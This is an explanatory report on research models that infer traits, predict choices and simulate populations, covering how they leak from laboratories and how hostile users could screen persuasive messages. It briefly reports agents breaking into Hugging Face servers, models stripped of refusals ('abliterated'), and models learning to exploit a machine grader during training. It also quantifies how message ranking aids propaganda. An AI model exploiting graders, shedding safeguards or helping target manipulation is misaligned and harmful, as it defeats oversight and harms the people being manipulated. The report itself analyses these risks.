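# Research models of human behaviour and how they leak from laboratories into deployed or hostile use

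## What these models are and how they can leave a laboratory

A human-behaviour model is a trained computer system that infers people's psychological traits, predicts their choices or simulates how a group of them would respond. Universities and AI laboratories build such models to study how people differ, to try out surveys and experiments before paying for real participants, and to test theories of decision-making. Most recent ones start from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which has learned a great deal about people from the text they write. Advertisers, political campaigns, fraudsters and security services are interested in the same abilities, and any of them can obtain a research model, in several ways without stealing it.

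### Three tasks

Inferring a trait means working out what a person is like from what they have said or done. For example, a model might read a few weeks of a man's posts about bad sleep and his mother's health, then return a score for anxiety. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained partly on pieces of writing paired with their writers' scores on psychological questionnaires. Once such a model works, it can assess people who have not filled in a questionnaire. This is useful to a historian with a box of letters, and equally useful to anyone who wants to assess a person without their knowledge.

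Prediction means using what a person has already done to estimate what the same person will do next. A supermarket, for example, might use a year of a customer's purchases to predict whether she will use a voucher for a coffee she has never bought. Researchers more often predict survey answers or moves in an economic game, because they can withhold the real answer from the model and check the prediction against it.

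Population simulation estimates how a group will respond, without modelling any particular person. For example, a town council with two drafts of a letter about recycling could have a model answer as a resident a thousand times for each draft, then compare the tallies. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) say the output should be accurate and checkable enough to use as if it came from human research subjects. They think language models are good enough for pilot studies, where a false lead does little harm.

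*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) fits all this into one expression, p(y | x, c; K), the probability of a behaviour y given a person's characteristics x, the circumstances c and general knowledge K of how people behave. Predicting a choice means finding y from x and c. Inferring a trait means finding x from y. Running a simulation means repeating the prediction for many people and looking at the spread of y. *BehaviorBench* also tests whether models can win games and solve economics problems, but those skills make a model a good player or research assistant, not a model of human behaviour.

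A model's accuracy about individuals is separate from its accuracy about a population. Suppose half a town would answer 1 on a five-point scale and the other half would answer 5. A model that always answers 3 is wrong by two points for every resident. A model that picks 1 or 5 at random is also wrong by two points on average, since it is exactly right half the time and four points off the other half. But the random model reproduces the town's division, while the first model describes a town of moderates. Huang and colleagues therefore score models on both their error per person and the distance between the simulated and real distributions, and they find that a model strong on one measure is not always strong on the other. Somebody who wants to manipulate a particular person needs accuracy about that person, but somebody testing a rumour on a city needs only an accurate distribution.

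General-purpose chatbots can attempt all three tasks. The harm from a specialised model getting out is therefore the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with other tools, which writers on AI policy call its marginal risk.

### What a prototype consists of

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, break an AI system down into datasets, code and model weights, together with the infrastructure, documentation, licence and finished product around them. A research prototype in this field has much the same parts, except that its data come from research participants and a good deal of it exists only in its makers' heads:

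- participant data, such as questionnaire answers, posts, interview transcripts and recorded choices, which people usually gave for a stated purpose;
- weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let whoever holds a copy run the model and alter it;
- code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, which may be close to useless without software libraries that only the institution has;
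- the written method, meaning the paper and its appendices;
- a running interface, often a web page, through which other people can send the model queries;
- the people who know how to build it, including everything they tried that failed and never reached the paper.

How useful these parts are depends on who has them. Weights are useful only to people with the hardware and skill to run them, while a well-designed interface also serves people who have neither. Solaiman and colleagues mainly argue that releasing a component and making it usable are separate steps, and that the second does much to determine who benefits and who can do damage.

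Few university departments could afford to train a large language model from scratch. Instead, they take an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised data set. Chiron was built this way, as was Centaur, a model of people's choices in psychology experiments. Most of what goes into such a model is public before the research begins. The laboratory adds a set of adjustments to the weights and the data used to make them, both of which it could in principle keep private.

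### Why nobody can call a copy back

A laboratory that offers hosted access to a model keeps it on its own computers and lets others send queries. In a gated release, the laboratory gives the weights or data only to applicants whom it approves or who accept its terms. In an open release, anyone can download the files.

A host has far more control over a model it runs itself than over a copy someone downloads. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do: monitor how people use the model, limit the number of queries, detect unusual activity, cut off a user, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. A hosted model can also refuse requests. When Ye and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, it refused 127 requests to score people's traits from their writing, even after retries. The host loses all of these powers over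 a downloaded copy. The new holder can train away the refusals, combine the model with others, shrink it to run on cheaper machines and pass the result on, all without the laboratory's knowledge. Gated release therefore gives the laboratory a say in who first receives the model, but very little control over copies made later.

Websites that host model files can take them down, which stops many casual users but does not affect copies that people have already saved. The cost of hardware is a firmer obstacle for very large models. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the graphics processors for the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 cost $200,000 or more. Human-behaviour models tend to avoid this obstacle because they can be much smaller. Chiron's base model has 35 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as that version of Llama.

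Theft of participant data is also harder to remedy than theft of bank cards, because a university cannot replace a participant's personality or medical history. If a volunteer withdraws consent, the department can delete her record, but they may not know who else has a copy. Deleting the record does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

### Five routes out

The parts of a prototype leave by different doors, and the person who opens the door is often on the laboratory's own staff.

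| Route | What moves | Who decides | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed data | Participants' answers, posts or recorded choices, sometimes with enough detail to identify them | Often nobody, when the cause is a careless setting; otherwise an intruder, or a researcher who publishes too much | No, once somebody has copied the file. The holder can only close the opening |
| Leaked or stolen weights | The model itself, ready to run | An insider, an approved recipient who passes it on, or an intruder | No. Websites can remove the copies they host, but private copies remain |
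| Rebuilding from a publication | The written method; no private file leaves the laboratory | The authors and the journal, then whoever has the skill, data and computing power to follow the method | No. A retraction does not take the text away from its readers |
| Transfer through people and contracts | Know-how, often with data, code or a licence to use the model | The researcher who takes the job, and the university, company or state body that signs | In part. A contract can end, but people keep what they know |
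| Trials on an unaware public | The model's output, such as messages or rankings, which reaches people who never agreed to take part | The research team, sometimes with the approval of an ethics board or a platform | The team can stop the trial and delete its records. It cannot undo the effect on the people it reached |

A real incident can span more than one row of the table. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, lists a breach at the French AI company Mistral in its incident monitor. The entry, *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), reports that a group called TeamPCP took 450 repositories of source code and training data and threatened to publish them if no buyer came forward. Mistral confirmed a breach, which it traced to a contaminated software development kit, and said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. Mistral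 is a commercial developer and the entry does not concern a behaviour model, but the incident shows that thieves try to sell code and training data, so a laboratory that secures only its weights leaves other valuable material exposed.

Better security would help with exposed data and stolen weights, but it would do almost nothing about the other routes, where someone legitimately publishes a paper, signs a contract or starts a trial.

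### One model, four fates

An imaginary case shows why it is worth giving "leak" a narrower meaning than the usual one of any unwelcome spread of research. A university psychology department collects social-media posts and questionnaires from 4,000 volunteers, who agree to a study of vaccination. It uses this data to fine-tune an open-weight model to predict which wording of a health message will persuade a given person.

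The department might share the weights with thirty outside groups, all of which sign its terms. A student in one group might then put the file on a public file-sharing site so that a friend can use it. This is a leak, whatever the student's motive and even though nobody broke in, because a research artefact has spread beyond the people its holders authorised. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked from a gated release in much the same way in 2023.

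Suppose instead that the department posts the weights itself, under a licence that forbids political use, and a campaign consultant downloads them to tune attack advertisements. This is not a leak, because the consultant was entitled to download the file and broke the licence only by using it for a campaign. The department may have a legal claim if it discovers the misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) considers such licence terms hard to enforce and cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

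A model can also leave through a transfer, which is an authorised or tolerated move of people, data or methods from research into a company or a state body. "Tolerated" covers the many cases in which a university knows of an outside business and asks no questions. For example, a department might keep its files private, but its lead researcher takes a job at an advertising company, which also pays the university for a licence to the model. Volunteers who agreed to a study of vaccination have then helped to improve advertisements, even if all the contracts were properly signed. The best-known case, Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, began with a university researcher who had his own company.

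In the last version, the department refuses all requests, deletes its spare copies and publishes only a paper. A firm then rebuilds the model by reading the paper, gathering its own data and training a substitute. It doesn't need the original training code and data, which Özcan and colleagues rightly say are necessary to reproduce a model from scratch, because it only needs a model that does the same job. A lack of data may not delay the firm for long either. Participants' individual answers to experiments are rarely public, so Ye and colleagues used software to generate virtual respondents whose answers matched the averages and spreads printed in 63 published studies, then trained a model on those answers.

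Each of the four ways a model can leave the laboratory calls for a different remedy. A department can respond to a leak by tracing the recipient who broke the terms. It has little control over an open release once it has posted the files, so it needs to make its decisions before then. The remedy for a transfer depends on what the contract and the participants' consent allow, and the remedy for rebuilding depends on how much detail goes into the paper. Trials on an unaware public are a separate case, because the model can stay on the department's own server while its messages go out to strangers.

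### When the release is deliberate

Open release is normal in much of science, and there are good reasons for it. Toh and Jain, who want to restrict the most capable systems, grant that open weights allow private use on one's own machine, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research and independent auditing. Private use and auditing matter more than usual for models of human behaviour. A clinic that runs the model on its own computer does not have to send patients' writing to a company, and outsiders who can examine the weights are more likely to discover that a model misjudges some group of people.

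Defenders of open weights also argue that openness improves security. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for public download. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that openness helps people find and repair vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the opposite effect seemed at least as likely to him. The disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a shared tool. The balance may be less favourable to defenders for human-behaviour models than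 in computer security, because a software company can patch a flaw that a public model helps to find, but there is no comparable repair for a person who is easily swayed by appeals to guilt.

A model can be misused even when the people who release it act in good faith. Ye and colleagues posted Chiron's code, weights and data for anyone to download. In their paper, they reserve the model for scientific research, rule out covert surveillance and unauthorised profiling, and warn that inferring people's dispositions could enable targeted manipulation. These conditions are sensible, but nothing in the downloaded files enforces them. Even safeguards built into a model's weights can be removed. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under "abliterated", the term for a model whose tendency to refuse has been removed.

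Toh and Jain consider the loss of control acceptable for systems of low capability, because an altered copy can do only limited harm. A university's fine-tuned behaviour model would usually fall into this group by the size of its training run. But their scheme also ranks a system higher if it specialises in a field where mistakes or misuse have serious consequences, and their list of such fields includes mass communication at scale. A small model that is good at choosing messages for millions of people could therefore pass as harmless by training size, yet belong among the most restricted systems because of its specialism.

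## How current prototypes are built and how well they predict people

The harm a leaked behaviour model could do depends largely on how well it predicts people. Published accuracy ranges from barely better than guessing to nearly as good as asking the person again, partly because the models differ and partly because researchers measure accuracy differently. There are two main designs. One gives a general-purpose chatbot information about a person and asks it to answer as that person would. The other fine-tunes a language model on records of what people have written, answered or chosen.

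### Agents made from interviews

The chatbot design can work without any extra training. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script from an existing research project, which covers people's life stories and their views on current issues, and added its own follow-up questions. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a chatbot's prompt, told the chatbot to imitate that person, and asked it up to four survey questions at a time. They first used OpenAI's GPT-4o and later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which produced the figures below.

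Participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, completed a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they did all of these again. They gave the same survey answer both times only 79.5% of the time, which is roughly the highest accuracy any simulation could achieve.

| Basis for the answer | Survey answers correct |
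|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer, every time | 59.3% |
| Chatbot given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Chatbot given her other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Chatbot given her interview | 69.4% |
| Chatbot given both | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given both, and trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participant herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

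Demographics such as age, race and politics predicted people's answers hardly better than guessing the most common answer every time. The interview added nine points. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by how consistently people answer. By that measure, the best chatbot version would be 92% as accurate as the participants themselves, which is less impressive than it sounds because always guessing the most common answer would score 75%.

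Much of the gain remained when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each two-hour interview transcript, with accuracy falling only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Using a bullet-point summary of the interview gave 68.7%, so the model seems to rely more on the facts people mention than on how they speak. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

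The interviews did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which players decide, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chatbot with both kinds of information missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have missed by 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players' choices were too close to those that would earn them the most. What people say about themselves seems to predict their other opinions better than it predicts what they do with money. After designing the study and collecting its data, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations.

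### Centaur

Centaur uses the other design. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly picks between two slot machines and tries to work out which pays better. The researchers rewrote each participant's whole session as text, including the instructions, the choices and their results. They then trained the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on this text, counting only its errors in predicting the choices, so that it learned to predict people rather than reproduce the instructions.

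They left Llama's own weights alone and trained a small add-on for each layer, called a low-rank adapter. If X is the input to a layer and W its original weights, the output changes from XW to

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are two narrow grids of numbers and α sets how much they count. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. W then holds a million numbers, but L₁ and L₂ hold only 16,000 between them at the width of 8 that Binz and colleagues chose. Over the whole model, the adapters amount to 0.15% of Llama's size. Anyone can download the rest, so a person who wanted to pass Centaur on would need to copy only this small file.

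The researchers tested Centaur on participants they had kept out of the training data. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for unmodified Llama and 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. These percentages are converted from the paper's log-likelihoods. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, and it kept its advantage when an experiment had a new cover story or an extra option. On logical-reasoning questions, which the training data did not include, its average was only 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

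These improvements are real, but they concern a narrow kind of prediction. Centaur predicts a player's next move from that player's earlier ones. Psych-101 mostly leaves out age, personality and income, though Binz and colleagues hope to add them so that later models can capture individual differences. Until then, Centaur would be of little use for predicting how a stranger will react to a message.

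Binz and his co-authors present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind and report that its internal activity matches brain scans better than Llama's does. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, that it proposes no mechanism, and that the same method could fit any behavioural data, including data that no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the idea that a model which reproduces people's choices must have something in common with how people think.

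Much of this dispute doesn't matter to someone who only wants predictions, except that there is little reason to trust a model's predictions in unfamiliar situations if nobody knows why they come out right. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used Centaur to simulate particular people in new studies, and it did worse than a general-purpose GPT model. They suggest that the cause may be Llama, their own formatting or questions too unlike Centaur's training data.

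### Be.FM, Socrates and OdysSim

Other teams have trained models on a wider range of data. Be.FM, a set of open models published in 2025, was trained on experiments, surveys and research literature. Socrates, from the same year, was trained on SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million responses to social-science studies. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSIM*, consider both too narrow. At Carnegie Mellon University, they combined 62 public data sets into 21.4 million interactions from chatbot logs, online discussions, role-play and other sources, and used SocSci210 for some of the later training.

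Zhou and colleagues think chatbots make poor stand-ins for people because companies train them to be helpful, which makes them long-winded and too agreeable. So they started with a version of the open-weight model Qwen3 from before that training, and continued its general training on their own collection, a stage called midtraining. Many of the conversations did not record who was speaking. For these, a language model wrote a short description of the speaker's role, aims and style. It was given only the first 60% of the conversation, so that the description could not reveal the ending.

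Midtraining reduced the 8-billion-weight model's perplexity on human turns from 12.54 to 4.95. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between for each next piece of text, so the model had become much better at predicting what people write. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a separate specialist for each of 23 tasks. The reward depended on the correct answer if a task had one that could be checked; otherwise, another language model graded the reply and wrote a critique. The team then merged the specialists into a single model by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others.

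The resulting model came first or joint first on 8 of the 23 tasks, more than any single frontier model, and did best in conversation. In a separate test with simulated customers of an AI assistant, its reactions scored 93.2 for realism, against 93.5 for real users, though sounding like a person doesn't show that a model knows what a particular person is like. Some of the other scores deserve more caution, because Zhou and colleagues found that training with a machine grader taught models to exploit the grader, and had to build detectors to limit this.

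### How Chiron works

Chiron, from Peking University, infers traits, predicts individual choices and simulates populations with one set of weights. Its input is whatever records the user has about a person, such as posts, essays or questionnaire answers. A language model converts the text it has processed so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Ye and colleagues use the hidden state at the end of the person's records as a summary of that person, h_p. The model processes text from left to right, so later questions cannot affect the summary.

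Chiron then scores the person on 109 constructs, the psychologists' word for qualities such as anxiety or honesty that nobody can observe directly. It does this without writing any text:

s_c(p) = a_c · φ(φ(h_p) − μ)ᵀφ(v_c) + b_c

Here s_c(p) is person p's score on construct c. The function φ rescales a vector (a list of numbers) to length one, so that only its direction counts. Subtracting μ, the average summary across people, removes what most documents have in common, such as their length and format. During training the model learns a direction v_c for each construct. The formula measures how closely the person's direction matches v_c, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The scale a_c and offset b_c convert this into the units of the questionnaire. If a man's match with the anxiety direction is 0.5, and anxiety has a scale of 1.2 and an offset of −0.1, his score is 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5.

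Ye and his co-authors chose this method because chatbots that write out a score tend to flatter people and place them too close together. A single model learns the three tasks by reducing three kinds of error, or losses, at once:

L = L_pred + 8L_meas + L_pop

The measurement loss, L_meas, is the average squared difference between Chiron's scores and reference scores. Only about 3,500 of the 53,073 training records for measurement contain the most direct evidence, which is writing by people who also completed a questionnaire. These include 56 records from the withdrawn myPersonality project. Another 23,400 or so contain only questionnaires, with some answers held back to provide the reference score. The remaining half is synthetic. For part of it, one language model wrote 25,000 first-person stories, and another compared 500,000 pairs of them to judge which showed more of a given trait. A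 statistical method for ranking competitors then converted the judgements into scores.

The prediction loss, L_pred, is −log p(y | R_p, q). It is large when Chiron, after reading a person's records R_p, gives a low probability to y, the answer that person gave to question q. Most of the million or so training answers come from questionnaires and surveys. Ye and his co-authors also used blogs whose authors had never taken a questionnaire. Software extracts statements about a blogger's habits and preferences, hides a quarter of them and turns the hidden ones into multiple-choice questions. If a blogger mentions long walks alone and a dislike of parties, for example, Chiron might have to guess how she spends her weekends.

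The population loss, L_pop, does the same for experiments, with virtual respondents in place of the real participants. If a paper reported that 100 people rated a job offer at 4.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the team would start from answers that various language models had given to the same questions. They would select 100 sets of answers and change as few answers as possible until the group's statistics matched the paper's. Formally, they minimise D_source, the share of answers changed, while keeping E_human, the mismatch with the published statistics, below a small limit ε. Across the 63 training studies, the virtual groups reproduced the published effect sizes with an average error of 0.012.

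All 100 invented respondents would share the same prompt but have different answers. A model that always gave the average answer would do badly on most of them, so training pushes it to match the spread of answers in the real group.

### How accurate Chiron is

Ye and colleagues gave the same tests to Chiron and to three models they class as frontier models: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the main results.

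| Test | Chiron | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between traits inferred from writing and self-reports | 0.390 | 0.320 to 0.353 |
| Share of individual answers predicted correctly | 0.504 | 0.393 to 0.418 |
| Average error in the size of experimental effects | 0.224 | 1.254 to 3.895 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that a score accounts for. Chiron's 0.390 therefore accounts for about 15% of the variation in self-reported traits, and the frontier models' scores account for 10% to 12%. If Chiron's scores were used to judge which of two randomly chosen writers is more anxious, the judgement would be right about 63 times in 100, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. The frontier models' scores would give the right answer 60 to 62 times, and guessing would give it 50 times. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the self-reports,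 but 63 in 100 is still weak evidence about any one person. This test also covers only nine of the 109 constructs. For many of the others, the main support is that Chiron's scores correlate with one another as the psychological literature would predict.

Predicting 50.4% of answers is a stronger result than it would be for yes-or-no questions, because many of the questions have five or more options. In one demonstration, the researchers gave Chiron six notes about a person's habits and changed three of them, one at a time, from disorganised to organised. Its estimate of how much the person would enjoy maintaining employee records rose in steps from 2.26 to 4.35 out of 5. The estimate from the unmodified Qwen model that Chiron is built on stayed near 1 until the last change, then jumped to 4.96.

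Chiron had trained on 25 of the 29 questionnaires and other sources in the main prediction test, though on different people's records. It scored 0.522 on those 25, compared with 0.425 for its best rival. On the four that were new to its prediction training, it scored 0.391 and the best rival scored 0.370. Most of its lead seems to come from familiarity with the kind of question, so its advantage will probably be much smaller on unusual questions.

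The difference is greatest for experiments. The usual measure of an effect, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. If a new version of a message raises agreement by half a point, and people's answers have a standard deviation of one point, the effect is 0.5. A chatbot could predict the half-point exactly, but if its simulated people agree so nearly that their standard deviation is only 0.1, the effect comes out as 5. This is why frontier models can have errors above 1 even though they get the direction of an effect right about 80% of the time. Chiron gets the direction right 90.5% of the time, but its main improvement is a more realistic spread.

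Chiron is much better than the other models at estimating the size of an effect, but no better at telling which of 53 effects were statistically significant, that is, too large for chance to explain easily. Its F1 score on that task was lower, at 0.678 against 0.741 to 0.785. F1 rises when a model finds real effects and falls with misses and false alarms, but it gives no credit for recognising that an effect is absent. Ye and colleagues argue that this favours models which call almost everything significant. They are partly right, since Chiron recognised 14 absent effects and the others only two to five. But Chiron found only 20 of the real effects, while the others found 29 to 31. If every correct verdict counts equally, Chiron got 34 of the 53 right and the rival with the highest F1 got 36.

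### Simulated people and real ones

All of these figures for Chiron come from its makers. Researchers with no model to promote have found less encouraging results. *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that digital twins, which simulate particular individuals, do not yet reproduce the views of the people they copy. Peng and colleagues provide detailed evidence for this. They made twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and preferences, then put both the people and their twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

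On their scale, where 1 is perfect, random answers scored 0.629, a chatbot that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, one given only demographics scored 0.746 and the full twins scored 0.748. The last two scores are statistically indistinguishable, so hundreds of extra answers brought no detectable improvement on this measure. The extra answers did help somewhat in telling people apart, raising the correlation between twins and their humans from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197, which still accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The twins' average answer predicted the true average about as well as the average from ten real people would.

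Park's team reports correlations as high as 0.86 for personality, but this figure and Peng and colleagues' probably measure different things. Peng and colleagues compare people with each other on one question at a time. They point out that an earlier version of the interview study compared each person's answers across many questions. Almost everyone rates themselves as more kind than cruel, so a model that reproduced only this pattern would score well on the second measure without capturing how individuals differ. The later results show signs of the same problem. Simulations based only on demographics had a correlation of 0.73 for personality, but guessing the average score for every participant would have produced the same average error.

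The two studies' findings also conflict. Peng and colleagues found that twins resembled the chatbot's default answers, and the stereotype for their demographic group, more than they resembled the people they were modelled on. Park and colleagues found the opposite in their newer simulations. When built from both interview and survey data, the simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the default 64%. The newer chatbot may explain some of the difference, but the choice of questions probably explains more, because the interviews touched on about half of the survey questions, while Peng's team deliberately asked about new topics. A simulation is likely to be most accurate about subjects the person has already discussed.

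Peng's twins also had consistent biases. They were more accurate for people who were educated, well-off or politically moderate, and their answers showed more trust in technology and were more often correct than those of the people they simulated. They reproduced people's tendency to stick with a default option in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. The same could be true of Chiron, since the 15 studies in its population test all came from published research that its base model may have been trained on.

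Simulations of whole populations also make large errors. For Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to build twins of several thousand survey panel members and asked the twins nearly 300 questions. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains that separate twins, unlike a single estimate for the whole public, allow two people with similar profiles to answer differently. The results were still wrong by 12 percentage points on average. The simulation overestimated approval of President Trump (46%, compared with an actual 34%) and underestimated the share of people who had heard a lot about data centres (3%, compared with 25%). The average error was 15 points for Black respondents and 16 for Republicans.

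The twins also left out some minority opinions. On nearly half the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose. For example, 11% of Americans want abortion to be illegal in all cases, but no twin did, so a campaigner could not have used the twins to test a message on people with that view. In other cases, the twins made a common view look nearly universal. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of twins thought China benefited more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real people. The errors also varied by chatbot. On a subset of questions, GPT-5.1 made the public look too extreme, while Claude made it look too moderate.

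All the participants in these three projects lived in the United States, and the errors may be greater elsewhere. Binz and colleagues admit that Psych-101 leans heavily towards rich Western countries. Ye and colleagues cite Chen and others (2026), who found that language models capture differences in preferences between countries only weakly. An American firm that simulated Indonesian voters, for example, would have little reason to trust the results unless it checked them against real Indonesians.

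### What each team released

Most of these teams gave away nearly everything they had made.

| Model | What outsiders can obtain | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Interview agents | Code, including the AI interviewer, with study materials and overall results | Academic researchers can apply for survey answers and simulated answers. Stanford keeps the interviews and the agents |
| Centaur | The model, which Peng and colleagues ran in their own tests. The data from all 160 experiments were already public | Meta's licence for Llama also covers models built from it |
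| OdysSim | Code, model and training data | Its makers offer them to support further research |
| Chiron | Code on GitHub, model and data on Hugging Face | Its makers want it used only for research, and not for decisions about hiring, credit, insurance or diagnosis. Each source data set keeps its own licence |

Peng and colleagues have also published their twins' data to accompany an earlier public file, which holds more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people and has been downloaded some 15,000 times. The team withheld the identifiers that would let others contact the participants.

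Park and colleagues were more careful. Their participants agreed only to academic research, and the team has not released the interviews, which contain the most private material, or the agents made from them. This protects the 1,052 participants but does not prevent anyone from downloading the interviewer and using it on other people.

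## What a hostile user gains from predicting reactions

People who write propaganda, scam letters or attack advertisements can usually think of many versions of a message but don't know which will work. Testing on real people costs money and may alert the targets, a journalist or a platform's moderators. With a model that predicts reactions, they can try a hundred versions on simulated readers in private and send only the one that does best. A health department can use the same method to choose between drafts of a vaccination leaflet.

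### Predicting the results of experiments

The main evidence that this could work is *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, which Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants in nationally representative American samples. These experiments showed different texts to different groups and compared the answers to measure each text's effect, giving 469 effects in total. The researchers gave GPT-4 the materials from each experiment and profiles of invented participants. The profiles covered age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and worldview, according to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* GPT-4 answered as each participant, and the researchers compared the average answers between groups, as they would with real people.

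The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. The correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model's accuracy did not come only from memorized results. Open-weight models also did well, so a hostile user could make such predictions without any company seeing the requests. A 2024 working paper on the same project, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. Its web page links to a public demonstration that forecasts how American adults would respond to an experiment.

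GPT-4's one consistent error was to predict effects about twice as large as the real ones. taz notes that human forecasters exaggerate in the same way. The error is serious for a scientist who needs to know whether a treatment is worth its cost, but it matters less to a manipulator. If three messages would really shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the third message still ranks first.

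Ashokkumar and her colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social-media posts likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated against COVID. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says a chatbot may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages yet still help somebody find the most effective ones in an existing collection. He wants safeguards against ranking and targeting harmful messages as well as against writing them. Ashokkumar's team included misuse among the risks they assessed, and surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and dangers. That informs other researchers, but it doesn't prevent anyone from giving a chatbot a list of posts to rank. A ban on such requests would also hinder public-health teams, who need the same ranking to decide which rumour to rebut first.

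### How much choosing the best message helps

The benefit of screening messages can be estimated with a short formula. Let s be the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, which measures how much they differ, and let r be the correlation between predicted and true effects. If both follow a bell curve, the message with the best prediction out of n will beat the average message by about

gain = r × s × E(n)

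E(n) is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the curve's mean. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The formula multiplies by r because the message with the highest prediction usually ranks first partly by luck. If its prediction is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and r is 0.4, its true effect will, on average, be only one standard deviation above the mean.

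The table gives the gain in percentage points when s is 1 percentage point.

| Correlation r | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

If the effect is the share of readers who come to agree with a claim, choosing the best of 100 messages would win over an extra 5,000 people in every million at r = 0.2, 10,000 at r = 0.4 and 20,000 at r = 0.8. Doubling r doubles the gain, while choosing from 1,000 messages instead of 100 raises it by less than a third. A propagandist who already has a chatbot to write drafts would therefore benefit more from a better predictor than from more drafts.

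The correlation of 0.85 from the working paper can't simply be put into this formula, because it comes from comparing very different experiments. Some treatments have large effects and others hardly any, and a model can get much of the credit for telling them apart. A propagandist's hundred drafts all make roughly the same case, so their effects are closer together and the same prediction errors do more to scramble their order. For example, suppose predictions are typically off by e = 3 points. If these errors are random, the correlation is

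r = s / √(s² + e²)

The correlation between predicted and actual effects is 0.86 across experiments whose effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. Among similar messages, whose effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation falls to 0.32, even though the model's errors are no larger. Choosing the message the model ranks highest out of 100 would then gain 0.8 points over an average message.

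Ashokkumar's team also tested GPT-4 on a task closer to the propagandist's, predicting 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many attempts to achieve the same goal. The model's predictions correlated less strongly with the actual results than in the main set, but about as strongly as those of pooled expert forecasters. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so an experienced campaigner may get more from such a tool than a beginner.

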